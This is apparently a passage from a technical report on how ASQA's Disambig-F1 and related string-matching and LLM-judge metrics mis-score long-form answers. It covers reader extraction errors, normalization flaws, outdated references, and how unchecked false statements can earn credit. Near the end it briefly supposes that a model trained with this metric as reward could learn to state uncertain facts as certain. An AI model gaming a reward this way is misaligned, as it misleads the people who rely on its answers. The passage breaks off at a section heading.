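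With that many labels, the evaluator may not need the reader. If the 200 cases are a random sample, the share that people accept estimates the true accuracy with a margin of about 7 points. The corrected reader score is slightly more precise than this for System A and less precise for System B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a method called PPI++ that combines the two. It starts with the human-labeled average and adjusts it using the automatic scores, which count for less when they are unreliable.

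Estimating the rates for one system and using them for all saves work but can make comparisons less accurate. In the example above, applying System A's rates to System B gives (0.380 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.44, which would widen the misleading gap from 4.5 points to 6.

Fiedler found a real case of this when an LLM judge, Mistral Large, marked two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw marks and 33.0 points lower after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3, with *s* − *f* at 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. A reading-comprehension model may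 not make errors this uneven, but the ASQA study is too small to rule them out.

### Agreement on single answers

An average over many answers can be accurate even when the scores of single answers are not, because some of the errors cancel out. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives the example of BLEU, whose correlation with human ratings of translations into English was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments of text. A similar difference appears in question answering. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, even simple overlap scores such as ROUGE-L reached correlations above 0.85 for whole systems on text questions. On single answers, scores from large language models had the highest correlations, about 0.6 to 0.8.

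The ASQA study compared only averages, so its correlation of 99.4 can't show whether Disambig-F1 identifies the better of two answers to the same question. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on individual answers. The study collected 5,236 long-form answers from seven language models, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. Most of the rated answers were to questions from datasets that lack the disambiguated questions Disambig-F1 needs, so the results for Disambig-F1 come from only 343 answers to 50 ASQA questions.

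The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of several measures and the human ratings on ASQA. This correlation compares how the two rank the answers, and its maximum is again 100.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with detailed instructions | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 |
| Exact match | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 32.4 |
| Disambig-F1 | 23.0 |
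| ROUGE-L | 11.4 |

The two studies measured different things, so the drop from 99.4 to 23.0 is not a contradiction. Xian and colleagues asked people to look for factual errors anywhere in the answer and for missing or redundant information. Disambig-F1 checks only the listed facts, so even a perfect reading-comprehension model would not match these ratings exactly.

Exact match agreed with the human ratings much better than Disambig-F1 did, although both check the same short answers and ignore everything else in the text. This suggests that the reading-comprehension model added more error than it removed, at least on these answers. Exact match agreed better for five of the seven language models, and Disambig-F1 for the other two.

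Results also varied widely between models. Disambig-F1 had a correlation of 59.1 with human ratings for Llama 3 8B and −8.9 for Solar 10.7B. Each figure comes from about 49 answers, so chance could move it by almost 30 points either way. Still, these results don't support using Disambig-F1 to decide which of two individual answers is better.

### Instability and missing evidence

Gao and colleagues had already decided against reporting the reader-based score when they created the ALCE benchmark in 2023. They write in an appendix that they left it out because they found it "not as stable", but they give no figures and don't explain what they mean by stable. They ran most of their systems three times with different random seeds, so the score may have varied too much between runs, but it could also have ranked the systems implausibly.

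Their human evaluation does not settle whether exact match was the better choice. It tested the benchmark's citation measures in detail, but people rated the answers as a whole only for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings on ASQA were between 3.7 and 3.9, with no significant differences between systems. The same systems differed clearly on exact match, where ChatGPT scored about 40 and Vicuna, a smaller open model, scored about 32.

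No published study appears to have compared a reader-based score with human judgments of answers from current models. The rated answers in Xian and colleagues' study came from models dating from 2024 or earlier, and the T5 systems in the ASQA study are older still. More recent validation work has tested other methods. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected human labels for 3,000 answers from models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Token F1 computed directly between the whole answer and the reference matched the human label only 28.5% of the time. An extractive reader is meant to avoid this problem by extracting a short reply first, but Balamurali and Cheng did not test one.

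In *ListQA* (2026), people labeled 3,313 items from lists written by GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and an LLM judge agreed with them on 92.8% of the items. This agreement is high, but a list of short items is easier to mark than a paragraph, and an extractive model would have nothing to extract from it.

The lack of evidence on current models matters because Disambig-F1 depends more on the reader as models get stronger. As accuracy approaches 100%, few wrong or missing facts remain to receive undue credit, and the observed score approaches *s*, the share of correct facts that the reader credits. Suppose two systems have true accuracies of 0.92 and 0.95, with *f* at 0.05 for both. If the reader credits 84% of the first system's correct facts and 80% of the second's, the less accurate system scores higher, at 0.777 against 0.763.

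## Why does the reader miss answers that are there?

The reference answers in ASQA contain almost every short answer word for word, yet they score 77.4 on Disambig-F1, compared with 94.3 when people judge them. Part of the gap comes from how the script compares strings, and the rest from extraction errors, where the reader returns the wrong span or no answer.

No one appears to have published a breakdown of these errors on long-form answers. Most of the evidence comes from reading-comprehension tests, which give the reader a Wikipedia paragraph instead of a model's answer. These tests show what kinds of errors readers make, but not how often those errors occur in long-form scoring.

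### Competing answers in one paragraph

A good answer to an ambiguous question contains several names or dates of the right type. One ASQA question asks who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, and its disambiguated versions ask about 2009, 2013 and 2017. Suppose a model writes:

> Bill Foster won the 2009 mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. Rick Kriseman defeated him in 2013 and won again in 2017.

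The first sentence is true, but it acts as a distractor for the 2013 question because it matches almost everything except the year. The second sentence has the right answer but mentions neither the city nor a mayoral race. A reader that relies on shared words will return "Bill Foster" and score 0.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) measured how easily distractors mislead readers. They took 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set and added one sentence to the end of each question's paragraph. To write the sentence, a program first altered the question. For example, it changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign" in "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It then picked a fake answer of the right type, "Central Park", and produced the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television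 distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer.

This left up to five sentences per question. In the main test, each model got whichever sentence led to its worst reply. In a milder version, it got one chosen at random. The table gives average F1 scores, with the middle figure for the models calculated from their individual results.

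| | Original paragraph | Random added sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random version is the fairer comparison, because with five attempts at a question people will sometimes make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Jia and Liang looked more closely at four models. When one of these switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

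Long questions were more vulnerable to distractors than short ones, because changing one word in a long question leaves many others for the distractor to match. For one model, questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases it still answered correctly and 11.8% of those it got wrong. The disambiguated questions in ASQA have a similar weakness. The AmbigQA workers changed each original question as little as possible, so two versions may differ only in a year.

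Training on distractors helped less than it first seemed to. One model's score on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after training on similar examples. When Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

Newer readers start from a higher score but still lose a lot. In *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, Tran and Kretchmar (2024) tested the smaller version of RoBERTa after training it on SQuAD 2.0. A distractor of the same kind lowered its F1 on answerable questions from 85.0 to 56.1. They suspected that the training data encouraged a shortcut, since each question in it has either one answer or none. So they gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second, artificial answer, and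 also changed the training objective. The resulting reader scored 71.9 with the distractor, though its score without the distractor fell to 81.3. Changing the objective alone did not help (55.0 with the distractor), so the improvement came from the second answers. The readers used for ASQA and ALCE are older than this method.

These losses don't translate directly to ASQA, because Jia and Liang designed their distractors to mislead, which isn't the purpose of the competing sentences in a long-form answer. But a paragraph that answers six versions of a question can contain five distractors for each. Stelmakh and colleagues named distractors as a likely cause of their low scores but did not test this. A direct test would give the reader only the sentence that answers a question, then the whole paragraph, and compare the two replies.

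### Text unlike a Wikipedia paragraph

In long-form scoring, both the questions and the text differ from the reader's training data. The workers who wrote SQuAD's questions had the paragraph in front of them, while ASQA's questions come from Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia articles.

In *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension*, Chakravarti and Sil (2021) measured how changing the questions affected a reader trained on SQuAD 2.0. The reader, based on ALBERT, a relative of RoBERTa, scored 89.1 F1 on that dataset but 62.0 on Natural Questions, even though it was given the relevant paragraphs. One question was about the minimum ratio of water to cement in workable concrete. According to the passage, the chemical reaction needs a ratio of 0.35, but such a mix may not blend thoroughly, and 0.45 to 0.60 is more typical. The reader returned "0.35" with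 a confidence of 0.81.

The change of dataset explains only part of the 27-point drop. Natural Questions has a stricter scoring script, and even a reader trained on that dataset reached only 60.1 on short answers, although it also had to find the right paragraph itself. Some of the loss came from poor decisions about when to answer. A separate model that estimated whether each reply was correct raised the score from 62.0 to 68.2 without changing the spans the reader had picked. Tran and Kretchmar saw a similar drop on another dataset, ACE-whQA, where RoBERTa scored 66.0 on answerable questions.

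Changing only the text has a much smaller average effect, at least when the new text is also from Wikipedia. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with versions that Wikipedia editors had later revised, and kept only questions whose listed answers still appeared in the new text. Across 16 readers, the largest relative drop in F1 was 3.06%. The larger version of RoBERTa lost 2.6% on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

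Readers do much worse on some questions than the average suggests. Wu and colleagues also assembled a set of 442 questions on which the revisions had caused errors, and the same RoBERTa model's score fell from 84.3 to 68.5 on that set. They chose these questions because readers had failed on them, so the drop doesn't measure how common such failures are, but the set helps show what causes them. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that every reader got right on both versions, but in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one reader failed. Copy-editing was involved in more than 40% of the failures, and people could still find the right answer in 86% of the failures that annotators checked.

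A reader can miss a fact because of a rewording that makes no difference to a person, so two language models that state the same fact in different words may get different scores for it.

The text of a chatbot's answer can differ from an encyclopedia paragraph in more basic ways:

- In a list headed "Winners of the mayoral race", an item might say only "2013: Rick Kriseman". The reader has to connect the name with a heading several lines above it, and no sentence says that Kriseman won.
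- In a table, dozens of other cells may separate a name from its column heading. Once the table becomes a single string of text, only the order of the cells shows which heading belongs to which name.
- A hedged answer might say that Charles X was king until August 1830, "although some historians also count his son, who is said to have reigned for twenty minutes". The qualification is useful to a person, but it adds a second candidate and casts doubt on the first.

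These are plausible problems rather than measured ones. None of the tests above used lists, tables or hedged text from a language model.

ASQA's published results offer one check on how much style matters. Two of its systems returned a single Wikipedia passage, which is the kind of text the reader was trained on. The table compares Disambig-F1 with STR-EM, which uses no reader.

| Answers | STR-EM | Disambig-F1 | Disambig-F1 / STR-EM |
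|---|---|---|---|
| People, reference answers | 98.4 | 77.4 | 0.79 |
| T5 with the writers' source material | 88.7 | 59.2 | 0.67 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 41.0 | 26.4 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia passage, JPR retriever | 45.0 | 25.8 | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia passage, DPR retriever | 30.1 | 16.7 | 0.55 |

The ratio is lowest for the Wikipedia passages, where it should be highest if unfamiliar prose were the main problem. Chance matches explain some of this, since a retrieved passage can contain the right name or year in a sentence that doesn't answer the question. But the JPR passages also had the lowest ratio of Disambig-F1 to human accuracy, and the human judges did not credit chance matches. These passages are also longer, which leaves more room for distractors. So differences in prose style probably don't explain most of the missed credit in ASQA. They could still matter for answers written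 as lists or tables, which the ASQA study did not include.

### Abstaining when the answer is there

A reader can locate the right name and still abstain. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Read + Verify*, sorted the replies of several readers on SQuAD 2.0 by type of error. Their best system added a verifier, a second model that compares the question with the sentence containing the proposed answer. About half of the questions had an answer in the passage. On those questions, the percentages work out as follows:

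| System | Correct span | Wrong span | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| Reader with verifier | 65% | 13% | 22% |

Hu and colleagues found that all six systems they compared wrongly abstained more often than they chose a wrong span. They concluded that detecting unanswerable questions was the main bottleneck, ahead of finding the span. Disambig-F1 uses RoBERTa as its reader, without a verifier. RoBERTa is stronger than these 2018 systems, so its error rates should be lower, but it can still abstain when the answer is there.

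Competing names can cause wrong answers, and they also make abstention more likely because the no-answer score only has to beat the best single span. Suppose the reader gives "Foster" and "Kriseman" a start probability of 0.3 each and the no-answer token 0.4, with the same values for the end. Each name then scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and abstaining scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The reader abstains, even though the two names together had 60% of the probability.

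A reader can also miss an answer when another sentence seems to contradict the question. Tran and Kretchmar tested this by adding distractor sentences with a "not" inserted. For a question about a body of water "to the east", the added sentence named one "to the not east". RoBERTa scored 30.9 with these distractors, which should be easy to dismiss, and 56.1 with ordinary ones. Readers trained on SQuAD 2.0 tend to return an empty reply when anything seems to contradict the question, even if the answer is elsewhere in the paragraph. This fits their training data, where many unanswerable questions contain a negation, an antonym or a swapped name. RoBERTa scored 46.4 on the same test when Tran and Kretchmar used training data whose unanswerable questions had not been written to mislead. It scored 65.8 when they trained it on SQuAD 2.0 with their own method.

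Answers to ambiguous questions contain many contrasts. For example, a model might write that the first Harry Potter film "did not open in cinemas until 16 November 2001, although it premiered in London on 4 November". A person can easily find both dates in this sentence, but a reader that treats "not" and "although" as signs that a question is unanswerable may abstain when asked for one or both. Some of the training examples reward this mistake, since 7% of a sample of SQuAD 2.0's supposedly unanswerable questions did have an answer.

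Wrong abstentions matter more, relative to wrong answers, as long-form answers improve. Suppose an answer set contains 95 of the 100 facts the evaluator asks about. At the error rates of the best system in Hu and colleagues' study, the reader would wrongly abstain on about 21 of the 95 and wrongly give an answer for about one of the other five. A reader that is reasonably balanced on SQuAD 2.0, where about half the development questions have no answer, is much too cautious for text that answers nearly every question.

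We don't know how often the reader misses answers that are there in ASQA, but an evaluator can get a rough count without human labels by listing the questions where the long-form answer contains a reference short answer word for word and the reader returns an empty reply. A few of these will be chance matches, so someone should read a sample.

### Answers that no single span contains

An extractive reader can only copy words from the text, so it misses answers that a person could work out but that the text never states outright. This limit comes from the reader's design, so better training would not remove it.

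Counts are a simple case. Suppose a long-form answer says that a series had "24 regular episodes and one special", and the question asks for the number of episodes including the special. The reference answer is "25", which isn't in the text. The reader scores 0 whether it returns "24", returns "one special" or abstains.

Working out a date can also require two sentences. Suppose an answer says, "Charles X abdicated on 2 August 1830. Louis-Philippe took the throne a week later." A person can work out that Louis-Philippe became king on 9 August, but the reader can only copy text from the answer, and that date isn't in it. The closest correct reply it can copy is "a week later", which shares no words with the reference.

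In other cases, all the words of the answer are in the text but not next to each other. A concise writer might say that the Harry Potter film premiered in London and opened in cinemas "on 4 and 16 November 2001 respectively". The date of the premiere, 4 November 2001, isn't a continuous span in that sentence. The reader can copy "4", for a token F1 of 0.5, or "4 and 16 November 2001", for 0.75. Tran and Kretchmar recommend that future datasets include answers made of several separate spans, as MultiSpanQA already does. Such answers would require a reader that can return more than one span.

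Pronouns are less of an obstacle, because the name is usually somewhere in the text. In the example about the mayors, "him" in "defeated him in 2013" refers to Bill Foster. If the question is who lost in 2013, the reader has to find the evidence in the second sentence and copy the name from the first. It may do this, or it may return "him" and score 0. The further the name is from its pronoun, the more other names are likely to come between them.

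None of these studies measured how often these problems occur with extractive readers. In ASQA's reference answers, 98.4% of the short answers appear word for word, as measured by STR-EM, so sums, combined dates and split spans can explain at most about 1.6 points of the gap between the reader and people. This limit is low partly because the writing software warned writers about missing short answers. Language models get no such warning, so their answers probably contain more facts that a reader can't copy. STR-EM also misses sums and split spans, so comparing it with Disambig-F1 would not reveal these cases.

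### Text the reader never receives

The evaluation code can also remove the answer before it reaches the reader. In the ALCE benchmark, Gao and colleagues cut every model output at the first line break because models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) may continue with irrelevant text on the next line. This was sensible for some of the models they tested, such as the original LLaMA, but it also truncates answers that use line breaks for organization.

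Suppose a model answers the French question like this:

> France had two rulers in 1830:
>
> - Charles X, until his abdication on 2 August
> - Louis-Philippe, from 9 August

The code keeps only "France had two rulers in 1830:". Both kings are gone, so the reader can't find either of them. The same facts can get any score from 0 to 1, depending on the layout:

| Layout of the answer | Text that remains | STR-EM | Highest possible QA-F1 |
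|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | All of it | 1 | 1 |
| One paragraph for each king | The paragraph on Charles X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| List with no introduction | The item on Charles X | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-line introduction, then a list | The introduction | 0 | 0 |

This effect follows directly from the code, so establishing it for a given answer takes no experiment, unlike most of the other effects in this section. Replacing the reader with exact matching doesn't avoid it, because *run_eli5_eval.py* shortens the text before computing STR-EM, ROUGE-L, the reader-based scores and the citation measures.

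The effect on a model's score across a whole dataset depends on how often the model uses line breaks, and no published figures appear to exist. A model that would score 40 without the cut would fall to about 30 if a quarter of its answers were lists with a one-line introduction and those answers were as accurate as the rest. A model that writes plain paragraphs would lose nothing, so the benchmark could rank it above a more accurate one.

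The cut probably had little effect on ALCE's original results. Most of its prompts included two sample answers, which showed the models what style to use. ChatGPT scored 41.9 on exact match without samples and 40.4 with two, so it evidently wasn't losing many answers to the cut even without them. But that ChatGPT model dates from March 2023, and the risk is greater for anyone who runs the same code on a current chatbot with a prompt that doesn't ask for a single paragraph.

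Replacing line breaks with spaces avoids the loss for instruction-tuned models. The reader then gets the whole answer, though it still has to interpret a list. An evaluator can check whether the cut has affected existing results by comparing the average answer length in the score file with that of the raw outputs. The script counts words after the cut, so a large difference means the cut removed much of the text.

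## What goes wrong when answers are compared as strings?

Even when the reader copies the right words from a long-form answer, comparing them with the reference can produce the wrong score. Token F1 counts shared words regardless of their meaning. The table shows six replies, scored by hand according to the *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0*.

| Reply | Reference | Strings after normalization | Token F1 | Is the reply right? |
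|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Philippe | Louis-Philippe | louis philippe / louisphilippe | 0 | Yes |
| 1914–1918 (with a dash) | 1914-1918 (with a hyphen) | 1914–1918 / 19141918 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 seasons | four seasons | 4 seasons / four seasons | 0.5 | Yes |
| tip A | tip B | tip / tip b | 0.67 | No |
| June 15, 1954 | June 14, 1954 | june 15 1954 / june 14 1954 | 0.67 | No |
| $3.5 million | $35 million | 35 million / 35 million | 1 | No |

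These cases are chosen to show failures, but it is still striking that every wrong reply scores higher than every right one.

Normalization causes four of the six errors. It joins "Louis-Philippe" into one word and turns 3.5 into 35 by deleting the decimal point. The script deletes only the punctuation marks on a standard English keyboard, so it leaves in curly apostrophes and the longer dash that many writers use for ranges. In an example from *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019), it deletes the "A" in "tip A" as an article. Without that deletion, the wrong tip would have scored 0.5.

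Replacing punctuation with spaces would fix "Louis Philippe", but it would also turn "U.S." into "u s", which no longer matches "US". "$3.5 million" would still score 0.4 against "$35 million". No simple rule handles all of these cases, and number words such as "four" need a separate rule.

### Partial credit for wrong answers

Token F1 gives every word the same weight, although a single word often decides whether an answer is right. When the reference is a full date and the answer "June 15, 1954" has only the day wrong, the answer scores about 0.67 because the month and year match. The answer "1954" is true but less specific, and it scores only 0.5. A model can therefore score higher by guessing the wrong day than by giving only the year. If the reference is just "1954", the right and the wrong full date both score 0.5.

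Comparing answers as strings is a particular problem for ambiguous questions, whose answers often resemble each other. Suppose a long-form answer says only that the first Harry Potter film came out on 16 November 2001, and the reading-comprehension model returns that date for both the cinema release and the London premiere. The date scores 1 for the cinema release and 0.67 for the premiere, where the correct answer is "4 November 2001". The long-form answer therefore gets 0.83 overall, even though it leaves out the premiere date.

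A score that ignores word order can also be high when the reply makes a different claim from the reference. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian et al., 2022) gives an example from computer science, in which the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the reply is "P is not equal to NP". Five of the six words match, so the reply scores 0.83.

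Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments of replies to SQuAD questions that did not match the reference exactly. People judged 55% of the replies equivalent to the reference. This share was similar across the range of F1 scores above zero, so a reply that scored 0.6 was about as likely to be accepted as one that scored 0.3.

F1 does worse when the wrong answers resemble the right ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on ROPES, a dataset in which most questions offer two options, such as "test A" and "test B". F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with human ratings on 500 replies that did not match the reference exactly. People gave about 400 of these replies the lowest rating.

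Wrong answers probably rarely received partial credit in the original ASQA study, where the rough estimate of undue credit was below 1%. This could happen more often on a dataset where most questions ask for dates.

### Extra words and missing aliases

A reader may copy a few more words than the reference contains. If the reference has *r* words and the reply contains all of them plus *k* others, then

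token F1 = 2r / (2r + k)

One extra word in an otherwise matching answer lowers the score by a third if the reference is one word long, a fifth if it is two words long and a seventh if it is three. For example, ASQA gives "June 14, 1954" as the date when "under God" officially entered the Pledge of Allegiance. The reply "Flag Day, June 14, 1954" is correct and more informative, but it scores 0.75.

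People also lose points when their answers are compared as strings. Each question in SQuAD's test set has at least three human answers. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer against the others. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most mismatches were over words that made no real difference. For example, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" have an F1 of only 0.67 when compared with each other.

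The loss is smaller for the kinds of answers common in ASQA. On the development set, people scored 95.4 F1 on names of people and 93.9 on dates, compared with 82.4 on verb phrases. A reader that chose spans as well as a person might therefore still lose about 5 points. That would explain, very roughly, a third of the 17-point gap between Disambig-F1 and human accuracy on ASQA's reference answers.

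Aliases can prevent these losses, but only if someone has listed them. Stelmakh and colleagues show an ASQA question that asks whom the "mother of dragons" in *A Song of Ice and Fire* married. Two of its disambiguated versions have the same man as their answer, but one accepts both "Khal Drogo" and "Drogo", while the other accepts only "Khal Drogo". The reply "Drogo" scores 1 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

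Bulian and colleagues scored three reading-comprehension models on SQuAD, first with one reference answer per question and then with all the available ones, about three on average. The extra references raised each model's F1 by about 7.5 points. The strongest model went from 87.3 to 95.0, slightly below the 96.8 that human raters gave it. A dataset with few reference answers per question can therefore make a good model look much worse than it is.

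Adding more aliases doesn't always help when answers differ in how specific they are. If someone asks where a football game takes place, the stadium and the city may both be good answers, but they share no words. Listing the city as an alias would give the vaguer answer full credit even when the person asking wanted the stadium.

### Outdated and disputed references

Sometimes the reference itself is wrong. Stelmakh and colleagues left out the 474 questions (7.0% of the candidates) that their writers had doubts about. They note that some of these doubts may have been misreadings, so the actual error rate could be lower than 7.0%. It could also be higher, because the writers weren't asked to research every answer from scratch and may have missed some errors.

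Other reference answers were correct when written but are now out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such answers in five datasets, including Natural Questions, the source of ASQA's questions. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, then searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, 24.2% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date in Natural Questions, and between 28.3% and 63.8% in the other datasets. One outdated reference names China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" gets no credit.

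These figures cover only time-sensitive questions. The search also made mistakes. People who checked a sample of the retrieved answers accepted 89.5% of them, so some references that look outdated may still be right.

Jiang and colleagues also report how often models lost credit for giving the current answer. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, this ranged from 9.5% for a small Llama model to 24.1% for GPT-4o mini. The higher figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated reference. It also helped extract the "current" answers from the search results, which may have inflated its agreement with them.

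ASQA should be less affected than these numbers suggest, because many of its disambiguated questions specify a time. The winner of the 2013 mayoral race in St. Petersburg, for example, won't change. Questions about the latest season of a show or the current holder of a record are more likely to go out of date, and a newer model will lose more credit on them than an older one.

### What people accept on a second look

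Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, rechecked the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a short-answer version of Natural Questions. Two people judged each answer with the help of a search engine, and a third settled disagreements. They accepted 493 distinct answers that exact match had rejected. The main causes were:

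- **Equivalent wording (50.3%).** The answer meant the same as the reference, as with "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar".
- **Incomplete lists (20.6%).** The question had many valid answers. For "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?", the references didn't include the Postal Service.
- **Different levels of detail (15.0%).** One gave a year and the other a full date, for example.
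- **Problems with the data (14%).** The question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. One reference named the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group, when the right answer was mestizos.

Accuracy was 24 points higher on average under human judgment than under exact match, but the gap varied widely between systems. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, went from 12.6% to 71.4% without examples in its prompt. With examples, it went from 33.9% to 75.8% and moved into first place. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match and token-F1 rankings had Kendall correlations of only 0.23 and 0.37 with the human ranking, where 1 means complete agreement.

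These correlations probably understate how well token F1 works within Disambig-F1. InstructGPT often answered in full sentences, which a reading-comprehension model would first reduce to a short span. For the other ten systems, most of which gave short answers, the correlations rise to about 0.85 for token F1 and 0.66 for exact match. Partial credit seems to help more than it hurts when systems give similarly short answers.

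*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that how well string matching ranks systems also depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, string matching ranked GPT-3.5 last of five systems, while people ranked it third. On TriviaQA, the two rankings were identical. This may be partly because TriviaQA lists many more aliases for each answer.

### Models that judge equivalence

An evaluator can replace token F1 with a model that decides whether two short answers mean the same thing. Bulian and colleagues trained one called BEM (BERT matching) on 9,090 of their human judgments. BEM takes the question, the reference and the reply, and estimates whether the reply is at least as good as the reference. The question matters because "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if someone asked which teachers are retiring, but not if they asked who went on strike.

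BEM agreed with people on 89.7% of test cases, compared with 76.0% for token F1 when any score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A better threshold, chosen on the training data, raised F1's agreement to 82.9%, which reduces BEM's lead from about 14 points to about 7. BEM's scores also depended less on the number of references, rising by about 4 points when all of them were used instead of one, roughly half as much as F1's.

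BEM suits Disambig-F1 because its training data and the reader's replies are both short spans copied from a text. Bulian and colleagues suggest that it could also replace token F1 in reader-based summary metrics, because it is simple to use. BEM would replace only the final comparison, so it could accept "Louis Philippe" but couldn't recover a name that the reader missed.

In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted replies that were more specific than the reference, whether or not the added detail was true. If the reference is "1954", it may well accept "June 15, 1954" even if the day and month are wrong.

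Kamalloo and colleagues tested BEM on the 493 answers that exact match had wrongly rejected. BEM accepted 56% of them, and GPT-4, given the question and the reference, accepted 72%. Neither did much better than exact match when the reference was wrong or the question was ambiguous, because both still judge answers against the reference.

Recent studies mostly use large language models for this comparison. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a model that saw only the question, reference and answer agreed with an expert on 98 of 100 answers to medical questions about images. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a majority vote of five models agreed with people on 184 of 200 answers to questions about scientific papers.

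Smaller models can be much less reliable judges. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared three models as judges of numerical answers about solar cells. Given the reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of right ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 17.0% of wrong answers, which inflated the measured accuracy from about 20% to 32.5%. Kamalloo (2024) reported that open models of this size or smaller agreed with people about as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, so their reliability may depend heavily on the type of question.

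String comparison is still used. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, scores answers on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, with SQuAD's normalization and token F1. But string comparison can undercount correct answers from current models. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied questions about images and examined more than 37,000 answers that official scripts had marked wrong. On datasets where the images contain a lot of text, up to half of these answers were acceptable. The problem affected answers copied from the image far more than single numbers or other simple values.

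How answers are compared can also change which model ranks first. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Gemini led on exact match, 86.7 to 85.2. When another language model gave credit for answers close in meaning to the reference, Claude led, 92.8 to 91.7.

Given the passage instead of the reference, the judge accepted about 95% of the non-matching answers to answerable questions, compared with fewer than half when it had to find them equivalent to the reference. Most of these answers were apparently reasonable readings of the passage that the references didn't cover, though this rests on one model's judgment.

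The judge also accepted over 90% of the answers that the two models gave to supposedly unanswerable questions. It may often have been right to do so, because some of these questions do have answers. The judge accepted 385 of Claude's answers, which is 7.7% of all the unanswerable questions in the test. In an earlier sample, a similar share of such questions, 7%, did have an answer.

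## How can false or unhelpful text earn credit?

The errors covered so far mostly lower the scores of correct answers. A long-form answer can also earn undue credit for something that is false or that it doesn't say. In mild cases, a nearly correct date earns partial credit. Full credit is also possible, because the reading-comprehension model extracts one short span at a time and nothing in the procedure checks the rest of the text.

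Stelmakh and colleagues printed several flawed answers by T5-O-5, the version of T5 that wrote from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Two show how such answers can earn undue credit. No one has published the reader's output for either, so the scores here are for possible outputs.

### False statements that no question covers

One of the two responds to a question about who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. It states that Rick Kriseman won the 2016 election and that Rick Baker won in 2017. Its last sentence says Kriseman beat Baker in 2017 with 51.62% of the vote. Only the last sentence is right, and there was no election in 2016.

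The disambiguated questions cover only 2017, 2013 and 2009, so T5's invented 2016 election does not lower its score. Errors about Kriseman's party or margin of victory would not lower it either. A false sentence lowers the score only if it changes one of the reading-comprehension model's answers.

A wrong answer also scores no lower than a missing one. When asked whom the "mother of dragons" married, T5 confused Daenerys Targaryen with a potter from a different series of novels and named neither of Daenerys's husbands. That answer scores 0, and so would "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. If a guess has a 30% chance of naming the right person, it earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

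This incentive would matter most in training. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that DR, their combination of Disambig-F1 and ROUGE-L, could serve as a reward for training models to write long answers. A model trained this way could learn to state uncertain facts as if they were certain, because neither metric checks whether a statement is true.

The high correlation with human accuracy in the ASQA study is not evidence against this weakness, because human accuracy also measures only recall. The judges could have given full marks to an answer with any number of false statements, as long as it included the needed facts.

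### Conditions supplied by the question

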